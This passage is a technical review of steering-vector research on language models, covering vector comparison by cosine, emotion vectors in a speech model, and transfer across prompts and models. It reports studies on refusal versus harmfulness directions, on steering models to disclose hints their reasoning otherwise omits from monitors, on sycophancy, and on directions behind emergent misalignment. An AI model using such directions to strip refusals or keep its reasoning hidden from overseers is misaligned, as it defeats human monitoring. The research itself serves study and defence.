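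Moshi's activations did distinguish anger, happiness and surprise, but steering with any one of the vectors made little use of the distinction. Kuli trained a probe to tell the three emotions apart and tested it on speakers it had not been trained on. At layer 24 it was right 68% of the time, against 33% by chance. In separate two-way tests, accuracy was 88% for anger versus surprise and 75% for anger versus happiness.

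Averaging also preserved the distinction between anger and surprise. Subtracting the surprise vector from the anger vector cancels the neutral mean and leaves the mean difference between the two emotions. In the toy example, this difference is $(0, 1, -1)$, which points directly from surprise to anger. It is small compared with the two vectors, which are long and nearly parallel.

Moshi's voice explains part of the failure. When Kuli had the model re-render real angry recordings, their anger score fell from 0.79 to 0.32, so even a perfect vector might not have produced convincing anger. But most of the probability lost from anger went to neutral speech, so this limit doesn't explain the drift towards happiness. Surprise scores fell less, from 0.59 to 0.46, so the failure to produce surprise is more likely due to its vector than to the voice.

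The results come from one model, one set of recordings and one classifier, with no human listeners. Steering also damaged the speech. For surprise, it raised the word error rate from 24% to 72%.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* found a similar gap in text models. A probe could tell whether a mathematical object belongs to a structure, such as whether the integers form an abelian group. On nearly true statements, where the object belonged only to a broader structure, the probe's AUROC was about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. The concept vectors did little or no better than chance at ranking members above non-members. A mean difference from questions about objects, read at the object's name, reached 0.82 to 0.89 on such questions. Averaging could therefore capture membership, but only with different texts,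 a different reference and a different token position.

### Subtracting what the vectors share

If a shared component hides the specific ones, the obvious repair is to subtract it. Kuli scaled the four vectors to length 1 and took their leading direction $s$, which had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with the three agitated emotions but only about 0.25, ignoring sign, with sadness. He then kept a fraction $\beta$ of each original vector's component along $s$:

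$$v(\beta) = v - (1 - \beta)(v \cdot s)\,s.$$

Finally, he scaled the resulting vectors back to a common length and steered with them on 240 sentences. The table gives the score for the requested emotion as a percentage of the score for real speech.

| Shared component kept | Anger | Happiness | Surprise | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26% | 79% | 30% | 145% |
| Half | 40% | 80% | 10% | 144% |
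| A quarter | 17% | 84% | 9% | 147% |
| None | 2% | 32% | 7% | 157% |

Halving the shared component improved steering toward anger. The unwanted happiness fell from 0.33 to 0.16, and anger exceeded happiness for the first time. The same change worsened steering toward surprise, and removing the component entirely ruined both. Steering toward sadness hardly changed, as expected, since its vector contained little of the shared component.

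The rescaling helps explain why the amount removed matters. If a vector of length 1 has a cosine of 0.9 with $s$, its shared part has length 0.90 and the rest has length 0.44. Halving the shared part and rescaling gives 0.72 and 0.70, so the vector still includes agitation but has a much larger part that could be specific to anger. Removing the shared part entirely leaves only the rest, stretched to 2.3 times its original length, without the agitation that angry speech presumably also needs.

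What remains after the subtraction also contains noise. The anger vectors from two halves of the speakers have a cosine of 0.65, which implies a reliability of about 0.79 for the vector from all ten, so roughly a fifth of that vector's squared length reflects the particular speakers. Only 12% to 21% of the squared length of each agitated emotion's vector lies outside the shared direction. Much of what remains may therefore reflect the ten speakers' habits rather than the emotion. This could be why surprise got worse, although nobody has tested it.

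#### Why the cosine turns negative

Removing the shared component changed the cosine between the anger and happiness vectors from +0.69 to −0.56. The subtraction alone can produce such a value, so the result does not show that the specific parts of the two emotions are opposites.

In the toy example, the true shared direction is $(1, 0, 0)$. Removing it from $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(3, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, which are perpendicular. But a researcher has to estimate the shared direction from the vectors. Their leading direction is $(6, 1, 1)$, which includes a little of what is specific to each emotion. Removing it leaves $(0, 0.5, -0.5)$ and $(0, -0.5, 0.5)$, which have a cosine of −1 because the subtraction took some surprise out of the anger vector and some anger out of the surprise vector.

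When three vectors are equally similar to one another, the procedure gives every pair a cosine similarity of −0.5, as subtracting the mean of three categories does. Moshi's vectors for the three agitated emotions are close to equally similar, and sadness contributes little to the shared direction. The measured −0.56 is therefore about what the subtraction would produce if the parts specific to anger and happiness were unrelated.

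Brain imaging researchers ran into this problem earlier, because many of them subtract the average response over all conditions before computing correlations. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) simulated responses to faces and houses with a correlation of 0.3. After the subtraction, the correlation was −1, as it must be whenever there are only two conditions.

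The subtraction also distorted how reliable each condition's pattern appeared. In the simulated data, the correlation between two separate sets of measurements was 0.7 for faces but 0.3 for houses, no higher than the correlation between faces and houses. After the subtraction, it was about 0.29 for both conditions. Houses appeared to have a reliable pattern of their own only because their new pattern was the faces pattern with its sign reversed. Garrido and colleagues recommend working with the original data in most cases. Researchers using steering vectors should therefore measure a vector's reliability before subtracting anything, since a noise ceiling computed afterwards can come from another behaviour.

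#### When subtraction works

Subtracting the mean is safer when the list of behaviours is long, because each vector then contributes little to the estimate of what they share. In the study of mathematical concepts, which had 136 concepts, the artificial cosine is only −1/135, or about −0.007. Subtracting one set of general mathematical texts from every concept gave vectors with average cosines of 0.68 to 0.79 across models. Texts about a concept scored almost as high on unrelated structures as on the broader structure that the concept belongs to. Subtracting the mean over all the concepts fixed most of this. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the AUROC for telling the broader structure from unrelated ones rose from 0.62 to 0.91.

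The study also found that the high cosines between concepts largely reflected the style of a mathematical derivation. When its author, Silvère Gangloff, steered strongly with vectors that still contained the shared component, 94% of the words in the output were connectives and similar words, such as "So", "Therefore" and "Let". Random directions did not have this effect.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed the overlap between two behaviours' vectors by making one perpendicular to the other at every layer, then steered with the adjusted vector. That vector still produced its own behaviour, but it also still induced the other one, so overlap can't be the whole reason that steering for one behaviour affects the other.

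### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a vector computed from the two groups could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. More prompts of the same kind would not show which, but harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers could.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these exceptions to find out what the activations represent at two token positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting markers that chat models expect after a request. They chose these positions because removing the markers made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms while the model processes the markers.

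At each position, they checked whether exceptions, such as harmful requests that the model answered, were closer to the cluster of activations for refused harmful requests or the one for answered harmless requests. At the end of the request, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so the harmful requests that the model answered were close to other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, the exceptions grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so those same requests were close to the harmless requests that it answered.

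The harmfulness direction is the mean activation for harmful requests minus the mean for harmless ones, measured at the end of the request. The refusal direction is measured at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. Adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone don't distinguish them.

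To separate the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No". For a harmful request, the model normally answers "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No".

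The result for the harmfulness direction is strong evidence, because the model gave an answer that it would never use to refuse. The result for the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" was already the right answer for harmless requests, and a vector that simply promotes negative words would also leave it unchanged. In one example with a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". Read literally, "No" would mean that the model now classified the request as harmless.

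A reader of the team's post objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The team replied that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by eliciting words the model has learned to use for refusals. Rewording the question so that "No" means harmful would test this. If the direction still pushed the model towards "No", it would be affecting the choice of word rather than the model's judgement of harm.

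The two directions also come from different token positions, which could lower their cosine even if they represented the same thing. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, provide some evidence against this explanation. They computed both directions in Llama 3.1 8B from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then computed another pair from the model's responses. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions were aligned with each other and so were the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular. (The cosine between the two response directions is harder to interpret, because the mean for harmful responses enters them with opposite signs.)

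At layer 12, however, all four directions were closely aligned. Chua and colleagues report the same general structure in five families of models.

### Checking a high cosine

The quickest check is to train a probe to tell the two behaviours from each other, rather than each from the reference set. At layer 24 of Moshi, probes separated anger and surprise from neutral speech 88% and 92% of the time, respectively, but they could have done so even if anger and surprise had identical activations.

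The probe also needs test data from new speakers, topics or templates, and a comparison with a classifier that uses only surface features of the texts. If the probe does no better than word statistics, its results may reflect only differences in vocabulary. In the study of mathematical concepts, simple word statistics separated texts about different concepts with an average AUROC of 0.98, better than the model's concept vectors at any layer.

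A model may still distinguish two behaviours whose vectors are parallel at one layer, because the difference may only appear in later layers. The cosine of 0.99 that Vennemeyer and colleagues found between two kinds of agreement came from early layers, where the activations mainly distinguished agreeing from disagreeing. By layers 20 to 30, directions for the two kinds separated them with an AUROC above 0.97.

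The next check is whether two estimates of the same vector, made from separate data, are clearly closer to each other than to the other behaviour's vector. Scherbakov and colleagues did this for all 1,036 of their concepts, using vectors from separate halves of the stories. They compared the distance between each vector and its nearest neighbour with the distance that noise alone would produce. Measured by the sine of the angle, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the noise distance for every concept in all three models. For Moshi, with vectors from separate halves of the speakers, the same ratio is only about 1.05 for anger and 1.01 for happiness.

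Two directions that pass this check do differ, but possibly only slightly. If self-agreement is 0.9975, about what Scherbakov and colleagues' largest samples imply, two vectors with a cosine as high as 0.985 could still exceed 2.4. Conversely, a tiny margin may only mean that the researcher needs more speakers.

The most direct check is to steer the model on cases where the two behaviours call for different responses. Buchan (2026) did this in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* with a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Llama 3 8B. The vector was the mean activation before the model disagreed with a user minus the mean before it agreed. He tested both sides of each topic, such as users who said the Earth was flat and users who said it was round.

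On topics where the model tended to agree with whatever the user said, such as whether cats or dogs are better, steering cut agreement by 89% from 93%. On correct statements of fact, it cut agreement by 14% from 96%. The vector was therefore not specific to sycophancy, even though the activations for the two kinds of agreement overlapped less than random splits of the same data would. Buchan found that the vector was equally aligned with both kinds, so alignment doesn't explain why one fell so much more. Perhaps the model's agreement with facts was firmer and took stronger steering to reverse.

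Testing only false statements would have hidden the problem, because the model agreed with fewer than 6% of them before steering and that rate could not have fallen much.

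## Whether a vector carries over to other prompts and tasks

A vector computed from multiple-choice questions may have no effect when the model writes an essay. Researchers can test whether a behaviour has the same mechanism in two settings by comparing the vectors computed in each, or by trying the vector from one setting in the other.

### The transfer matrix

Suppose the same behaviour can occur in several settings, such as different topics, prompt templates or languages. The researcher computes one vector in each setting, scales them all to the same length, and steers with every vector in every setting. (The settings can even be different models, but a vector then needs translating into the other model's activation space.) The results form a transfer matrix with entries

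$$T_{ij} = B_j(v_i) - B_j(0),$$

where $B_j(v_i)$ is the score for the behaviour in setting $j$ while the vector from setting $i$ steers the model, and $B_j(0)$ is the score without steering. Each row belongs to a vector and each column to a test setting. The diagonal shows how each vector does in its own setting.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat away from sycophancy with each of two vectors. One vector came from questions about language-processing research and the other from political questions. Each entry in the results matrix is the drop in the average probability of the sycophantic answer.

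| Vector computed from | Tested on research questions | Tested on political questions |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 0.132 | 0.008 |
| Political questions | 0.036 | 0.038 |

Read along the rows, the research vector kept 6% of its effect on the other topic and the political vector kept 95%, so the political vector looks far more general. The columns tell a different story. On research questions, the political vector had only 27% of the effect of the vector computed there, and on political questions the research vector had 21%. Neither transferred well. The columns give the fairer comparison, because all the entries in a column share the same questions and the same unsteered behaviour. (The two political entries are small enough that the gap between them could be noise.)

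Larger matrices tend to show one of a few patterns:

- If only the diagonal is large, each vector is specific to its own setting.
- If the entries are similar all the way down each column, the test setting decides the size of the effect and the vectors are interchangeable.
- If a whole column is near zero, diagonal included, no vector works in that setting. This is not evidence of poor transfer, because there was no effect to transfer.
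- If a whole row is near zero but other vectors work in the same settings, the vector itself is probably bad.

Uniform columns could also mean that adding any vector of that size has the same effect, so this matrix needs a row for random vectors too. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested vectors for 12 languages on maths problems. Average accuracy was 65.9% with a language's own vector, 63.6% with the nearest language's, 62.1% with the farthest language's and 62.4% with a random vector. Without the random-vector result, the 62.1% could have been mistaken for weak transfer.

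### Changed instructions

In 2024, Tan and colleagues ran an early large test of transfer, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They added each vector at seven strengths and measured the gap between the logits of the two answers. They defined steerability as the slope of that gap against strength. Even when the setting stayed the same, steerability varied widely from question to question. On several sets, steering moved the gap the wrong way for almost half of the questions.

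They then changed the instructions. A vector computed from plain questions had to work after a user message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." In a harder version, the vector came from questions with an encouraging system prompt (the standing instruction a chat model receives first), and the test questions came with a discouraging user message, or the other way round. To measure transfer from setting $A$ to setting $B$, they divided the steerability $s$ of the transferred vector by that of the vector computed in $B$:

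$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}.$$

This ratio compares two entries in the same column of the transfer matrix. It means little when the denominator is small, so one analysis left out settings whose own vector had a steerability below 0.25.

Steering was weaker on average under the changed instructions, especially in Qwen, and it failed for several behaviours. But the behaviours that were easy to steer mostly stayed easy. The rank correlation between steerability under the original and changed instructions was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Largely the same behaviours were steerable in both models, even though each model had its own vectors. The correlation between the models was 0.77 under the original instructions and 0.59 under the changed ones.

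Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved alike. The difference in unsteered behaviour had a correlation of only −0.26 with relative steerability in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen, compared with −0.63 and −0.86 for its correlation with the cosine between the vectors. Similar behaviour therefore predicted similar vectors, but it predicted poorly whether those vectors would transfer. Part of this contrast may be noise, since a ratio of two slopes is harder to measure than a cosine. The result is awkward for anyone who wants to use steering, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

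### From short questions to longer writing

Later studies have changed the task as well as the instructions. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, computed 36 vectors for writing styles from answers to short general questions, then applied them to two models writing summaries and emails. Many styles became weaker, more often in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and text organised under headers carried over poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became stronger.

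It is hard to tell how much of this is a failure of transfer, because Subbiah and colleagues did not compute vectors from summaries or emails. The matrix therefore has no diagonal entries for those columns. A vector computed from summaries might have been just as ineffective at producing second-person narration in a summary. The researchers suggest something similar, noting that summaries are usually impersonal and that it may be hard to make a model add a strong style to them.

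Raj took vectors computed from multiple-choice questions and tested them on free text in four models, with a language model scoring the responses from 0 to 4. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the score from 2.29 to 1.35, and adding it raised the score to 2.77. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51. Steering for hallucination and steering against it both raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08, which looks more like general damage to accuracy than control over hallucination. Raj used only 24 prompts per behaviour and did not check the scores against human judgements.

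### Making models admit to hints

Nguyen and colleagues measured full transfer matrices for a safety problem. People can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but only if the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, and computed vectors meant to make the model mention the hint. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in a block of metadata, a way to exploit the grader, or an unethical insider tip. They used all four hints on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used only the professor hint in the steering experiments on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

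They built the vectors in four ways:

- the mean activation on responses that mentioned the hint minus the mean on responses that didn't;
- the same subtraction with responses filled in from templates;
- a vector optimised to make the model write responses that mention the particular hint;
- a vector optimised to make the model write that it will consider the hints in the problem, without naming any.

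Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. It had almost no effect in Gemma-3 4B, and in Qwen-3.5 9B it produced small gains on GPQA with some hints, so most columns for the smaller models can't be used to judge transfer. The table gives the results for Gemma-3 12B with the professor hint, where the first kind of vector came from the same questions it was tested on.

| Questions | Layer | Responses that gained a mention | Responses that lost one | Change in share mentioning the hint |
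|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10 | 29% | 3% | +0.26 |
| BBH | 3 | 13% | 3% | +0.10 |
| GPQA | 15 | 22% | 16% | +0.06 |

On GPQA, the vector altered whether the model mentioned the hint in 38% of responses, compared with 32% on MMLU. The overall change on GPQA was still small because about two in five of those alterations were in the opposite direction to the one intended. The method used to construct the vector made little difference. On MMLU, all four kinds of vector gave gains between 0.24 and 0.28.

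#### The test setting decided the effect

Values within each column of the matrices were similar, meaning that a vector's effect depended mainly on the setting it was tested in. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector computed with one hint worked about as well on a second hint as the second hint's own vector. In Qwen, vectors computed on MMLU and BBH did nothing useful on those question sets but still increased mentions on GPQA. Across all three models, the effect of a transferred vector correlated strongly with the effect of the test setting's own vector (0.87 for hints and 0.97 for question sets). It correlated only weakly with the transferred vector's effect in the setting it was computed on (0.11 and 0.22).

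The first two correlations are somewhat inflated, because both effects were measured on the same questions against the same unsteered responses. When Nguyen and colleagues used separate halves of the questions for the two effects, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. Halving the data also adds noise, and after the correction used for noisy cosines, both correlations were consistent with 1, though the estimate for hints was imprecise.

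They also warn that they chose a different layer for each setting, so the differences between MMLU, BBH and GPQA could come from the layers. The matrix is some evidence against this. They added each vector at its own layer, so every column includes vectors from layers 3, 10 and 15, yet the columns are uniform. If the layer mattered most, the rows would be uniform instead.

A more serious concern is that the vector's direction may not have mattered. On MMLU, the gain was 0.28, 0.26 and 0.28 at three steering strengths, although the largest strength was three times the smallest. Optimised vectors that were nearly perpendicular to the mean differences had similar effects. A gain that depends on neither strength nor direction could come from disturbing the model in almost any way. Steering with random vectors would have settled the question, but the planned experiments did not include it.

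The gain on MMLU was useful, whatever its cause. The share of responses that chose the hinted answer rose only from 32% to 35%, so steering did not simply make the model rely on the hint. Among responses that chose the hinted answer, the share that failed to mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. On GPQA this share fell only from 39% to 37%, so most of the extra mentions came from responses that had not followed the hint.

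#### Where the cosines misled

Predicting transfer from the vectors' cosines would have led to errors in both directions. In Gemma-3 12B, the GPQA and MMLU vectors had a cosine of 0.78, while the BBH vector had cosines of only 0.15 and 0.04 with them. The BBH vector still increased mentions on MMLU. In Qwen, as mentioned earlier, the vectors were moderately aligned (0.33 to 0.46), but steering had little effect.

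The low cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because the BBH vector came from layer 3 and the others from much later layers. When templated responses allowed a comparison at a common layer, vectors for the four hints had an average cosine of 0.88 in Gemma-3 12B. The average was also 0.88 in Gemma-3 4B, where steering did almost nothing, so the cosine did not indicate which model responded to steering. Shared wording in the templates may have raised both figures.

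### Function vectors and new templates

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied transfer for simple tasks with definite answers, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. A function vector is a direction that makes the model perform a task. Nadaf computed each one as the mean activation on prompts with worked examples minus the mean on prompts without any. The study covered 12 tasks and six models, with eight templates per task, from "The opposite of {X} is" to "antonym({X}) =". Eight templates give 56 ordered pairs per task, or 4,032 across all tasks and models.

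Changing the template usually reduced accuracy little, if at all. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on opposites was 0.74 whether the vector came from the same template or another. With a vector from another template, accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.89 on plurals and fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on past tenses. It fell most on English-to-Spanish translation, from 0.83 to 0.66, mainly because a few templates gave weak vectors. Transfer between different styles of template, such as a question and a line of code, was no worse than transfer within a style. Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and strengths, which inflates the figures both with and without a change of template.

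How well a vector worked on its own template correlated with how well it worked on others, at 0.80 to 0.93. This seems to contradict the results for hints, where the training setting hardly mattered. Part of the explanation is probably that tasks differ in difficulty. If a model can easily form plurals, every template for plurals will be both a good source of vectors and a good target for them.

Cosine similarity barely predicted accuracy on the new template, with a correlation between −0.20 and +0.13 depending on the model. The task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variation in accuracy, and adding cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. An earlier study of three tasks had found a correlation of −0.57, but on two of those tasks steering hardly worked even with the original template.

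Nadaf also counts cases in which two vectors had a cosine above 0.80 but transfer accuracy was below 0.40, and finds many in every model. These counts exaggerate how often cosine fails to predict transfer. For synonyms in the base Llama model, a vector reached only 0.36 on its own template, so transfer with no loss would still have counted as a failure. Dividing by the diagonal entry, as Tan and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

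### From one language to another

Figures of speech are a hard test of whether vectors transfer between languages, because idioms rarely keep their meaning in translation. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in up to six languages by subtracting activations on literal image captions from activations on figurative examples in the same language. They then used the vectors to steer four models as they continued a literal caption in a different language. Over 408 combinations, steering raised the share of continuations with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. The increase was largest for metaphor, at 17 percentage points, and was only one point for sarcasm.

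Some languages were much better sources than targets. In Qwen3-8B, vectors from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, but vectors from other languages lowered it slightly in Bengali. German was the reverse, with an average gain of 6.7 points as a source and 19.4 as a target. Every vector from another language worked better in German than the German vector did. The poor results in Bengali probably reflect a limit of the model, since Qwen3-8B used a figure of speech in Bengali only 21% of the time when told outright to do so. Ministral-3-8B did so 61% of the time, and vectors from other languages did work in Bengali in that model.

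Liu and colleagues also split each language's vector into the part along the average of the other languages' vectors and the remainder. In 15 of 24 combinations of model and language, that average worked at least as well as the language's own vector. The remainder always worked less well than the whole vector. This is good evidence that the languages share a component that affects the text. The component may not be specific to one figure of speech, because every vector points away from image captions and, in a further test on English and Chinese, averages of vectors for the wrong figures of speech also raised the rate.

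### When cosine predicts transfer

Cosine predicts transfer somewhat better when the vectors represent different behaviours or concepts. Raj steered with the vector for one behaviour and measured another, for every pair of seven behaviours at seven depths in four models. The cosine between the two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect. Ignoring the signs of both reduced this to 0.04, so the cosine weakly predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. At most depths the average effect was below 0.02, which left little to predict. Zeng and colleagues moved vectors between text and images. The rank correlation between cosine and transfer for these vectors was 0.38, over 63 combinations of concept, model and layer range.

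A linear approximation explains why these correlations are modest. For a small push, let $g_j$ be the direction that raises the behaviour fastest in setting $j$. If every vector has length 1 and the steering strength is $\alpha$, then

$$T_{ij} \approx \alpha\, g_j \cdot v_i = \alpha\, \lVert g_j \rVert \cos(g_j, v_i).$$

Every effect in a column scales with the length of $g_j$, so effects are large in a responsive setting and small in an unresponsive one, regardless of the vectors' cosines with each other. Within a column, the effect depends on each vector's cosine with $g_j$, not on its cosine with $v_j$, the vector computed in that setting.

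The two are related, but loosely. Let $c$ be the cosine between $v_j$ and $g_j$, and $s$ the cosine between $v_i$ and $v_j$. If the part of $v_i$ that is perpendicular to $v_j$ has no bearing on the behaviour, the transferred vector keeps a share $s$ of the effect. In general, though, that part can help or hurt:

$$cs - \sqrt{(1-c^2)(1-s^2)} \;\le\; \cos(g_j, v_i) \;\le\; cs + \sqrt{(1-c^2)(1-s^2)}.$$

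With $s = 0.8$ and $c = 0.9$, the limits are 0.46 and 0.98, so the transferred vector has at least half the effect of the setting's own. With $s = 0.8$ and $c = 0.5$, they are −0.12 and 0.92, so it might do nothing or work much better. For positive $c$ and $s$, the geometry guarantees an effect in the right direction only if

$$c^2 + s^2 > 1.$$

A vector can steer well with a small $c$ if it is long enough. At $c = 0.1$, the guarantee requires a cosine above 0.995 between the two vectors. However, a low cosine doesn't rule out transfer. With $c = 0.5$ and $s = 0.04$, the same formula gives an upper limit of 0.89, which is higher than the value for the setting's own vector. In practice, the vectors from Braun's prompt styles steered about equally well despite cosines as low as 0.07.

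Cosine is therefore most useful for deciding which vectors to try first, provided that they come from the same layer and similar prompts, and that steering works in the target setting. Transfer is also likely when the cosine is very close to 1 and the two settings respond similarly to steering. The published results give no reason to trust the cosine over the transfer test when comparing different versions of one behaviour, vectors from different layers, or vectors built by different methods. With four settings, the transfer test takes 16 steered runs and four unsteered runs, plus four runs for each random vector.

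## Comparing vectors from different models

The cosine between refusal vectors from two separately trained models is usually meaningless, even if both models refuse the same requests for the same reasons. A cosine is calculated by multiplying corresponding entries of the two vectors. But training starts from random weights, and nothing in training fixes which direction of the residual stream will represent refusal, so the first entry in one model's vector has no particular relation to the first entry in the other's. If the models have different widths, the cosine is undefined.

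Suppose a toy model has the refusal vector $(3, 4)$. If we rotate its whole residual stream by 90 degrees and adjust the weights to match, the new model gives the same answer to every prompt, but its refusal vector is $(-4, 3)$, which has a cosine of 0 with the original. Cain pointed out this freedom to change coordinates.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that were each trained on a single language. Direct comparison found a representation's correct match in another model 0.2% of the time, which rose to 88.7% after one learned rotation.

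Vectors from fine-tuned versions of one base model can usually be compared directly, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the axes stay largely the same. Varshney could compare a model directly with its compressed copies for this reason. Separately trained models don't share axes, so a researcher has to learn a map from one activation space to the other, or compare only how the vectors within each model relate to one another.

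### Swapping vectors between versions of one model

When two models share their axes, the simplest test is to add a vector from one, the donor, to the activations of the other, the recipient. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They used reinforcement learning, rather than mean differences, to obtain one vector per layer that improved the donor's answers to maths problems. They then added the whole set to the recipient.

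The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks, followed by the share of the recipient's own improvement that each donor's vectors achieved.

| Recipient | No vectors | Own vectors | Base model's vectors | Instruct version's vectors | Math version's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 0.5 | 22.7 | | 38% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 13.4 | 23.8 | 94% | | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Math | 11.3 | 34.1 | 36% | 21% | |
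| Qwen2.5-7B base | 12.0 | 36.4 | | 36% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 35.8 | 38.9 | 55% | | −34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Math | 14.3 | 42.8 | 32% | 5% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.9 | 9.2 | | 28% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.3 | 21.8 | 74% | | |

Most swaps helped. The percentages for Qwen2.5-7B Instruct mean little, because its own vectors improved its score by only three points.

The 74% for Llama's Instruct version depended on the prompt format. In that test, both versions used the base model's format. When the Instruct version used a chat format instead, the base model's vectors barely changed its score, which was 11.7 with them and 11.8 without. The recipient's weights, and therefore its axes, were the same in both tests, so a failed swap does not show that two versions have different axes.

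A successful swap may also do little more than make the model's choices less random. The scores come from random sampling, and an unsteered model does better if it always picks the most probable token. For Qwen2.5-7B Math, that change raises the score from 14.3 to 24.8, which is 37% of the improvement from its own vectors and more than either donor's vectors achieved. Vectors trained the same way for a task other than maths would be a useful comparison.

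*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses shared axes to explain how one model can pass a preference to another. If a model (the teacher) is told to love owls and writes sequences of numbers, a copy of the same model (the student) fine-tuned on those numbers can come to love owls too. The teacher's vector is its mean activation with the owl instruction minus its mean activation with a neutral one. The student's vector is its mean activation after fine-tuning minus the original model's. Because this subtraction uses activations from two models, it makes sense only if they share axes.

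The cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily during fine-tuning, but stayed near 0.1 for students trained on ordinary number sequences. Adding the student's vector to the original model also produced the preference without fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the vector represents the same thing in both versions of the model.

The effect mostly fails between unrelated models. To find out why, Blank and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B towards ten traits, using each model's own vectors. They measured whether steering helped a model predict text that the other had written while showing the same trait. Steering reliably helped each model predict its own text. But steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences and had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's ordinary text. Steering helped in every combination of two OLMo versions, Instruct and Think.

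A trait vector thus seems to have side effects on unrelated text, and these side effects are shared by related models but mostly not by unrelated ones. The experiment doesn't show whether OLMo's vectors would work in Qwen, because no vector was transferred between models.

### Do misaligned models share a direction?

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case in which fine-tuned models seem to share a direction. In *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) took a direction from one misaligned model and ablated it in others fine-tuned on different datasets. Those models became less misaligned too. The directions computed from the different models mostly had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.8.

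*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that this agreement depends on the format of the training data. Models fine-tuned on bad advice or general chat had similar directions, but the cosines between these and directions from models fine-tuned on code were low and sometimes negative, at every layer. In the same study, ablating a direction from a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on insecure code made a version trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. Ablating the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned.

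The high cosines among the advice models may therefore partly reflect what their training data had in common besides harmfulness. The study of 24 fine-tuned copies showed that fine-tuning can add a large shared shift even to models with different traits. But such a shift wouldn't explain why ablation reduces misalignment in several of the advice models.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the direction before any misaligned fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker. The four main directions of this difference had an average overlap of 0.51 across four subjects, including code, compared with less than 0.001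 for random sets of four directions.

Nadaf then examined three published fine-tuned versions, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Their activations had all shifted in nearly the same direction, with a sharing index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of matched size. This comparison is lenient because random changes involve no training, while all three versions were trained on advice. A comparison with versions fine-tuned on good advice would be stricter.

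The interventions are stronger evidence than the index. Adding the original model's persona directions to its activations caused misalignment in up to 45% of its answers, while adding a random vector of the same length had no such effect. In an already misaligned model, ablating the persona directions during generation removed 36% of the misalignment, while ablating random directions removed none. Ablating the persona directions throughout fine-tuning prevented misalignment completely, but also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

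These results are compatible if the advice models strengthened something already in the original model. They don't settle the dispute about code. Nadaf used code, among other subjects, to find the persona directions, but all three models in the comparison of shifts were trained on advice. The next step would be to add a model trained on insecure code to that comparison.

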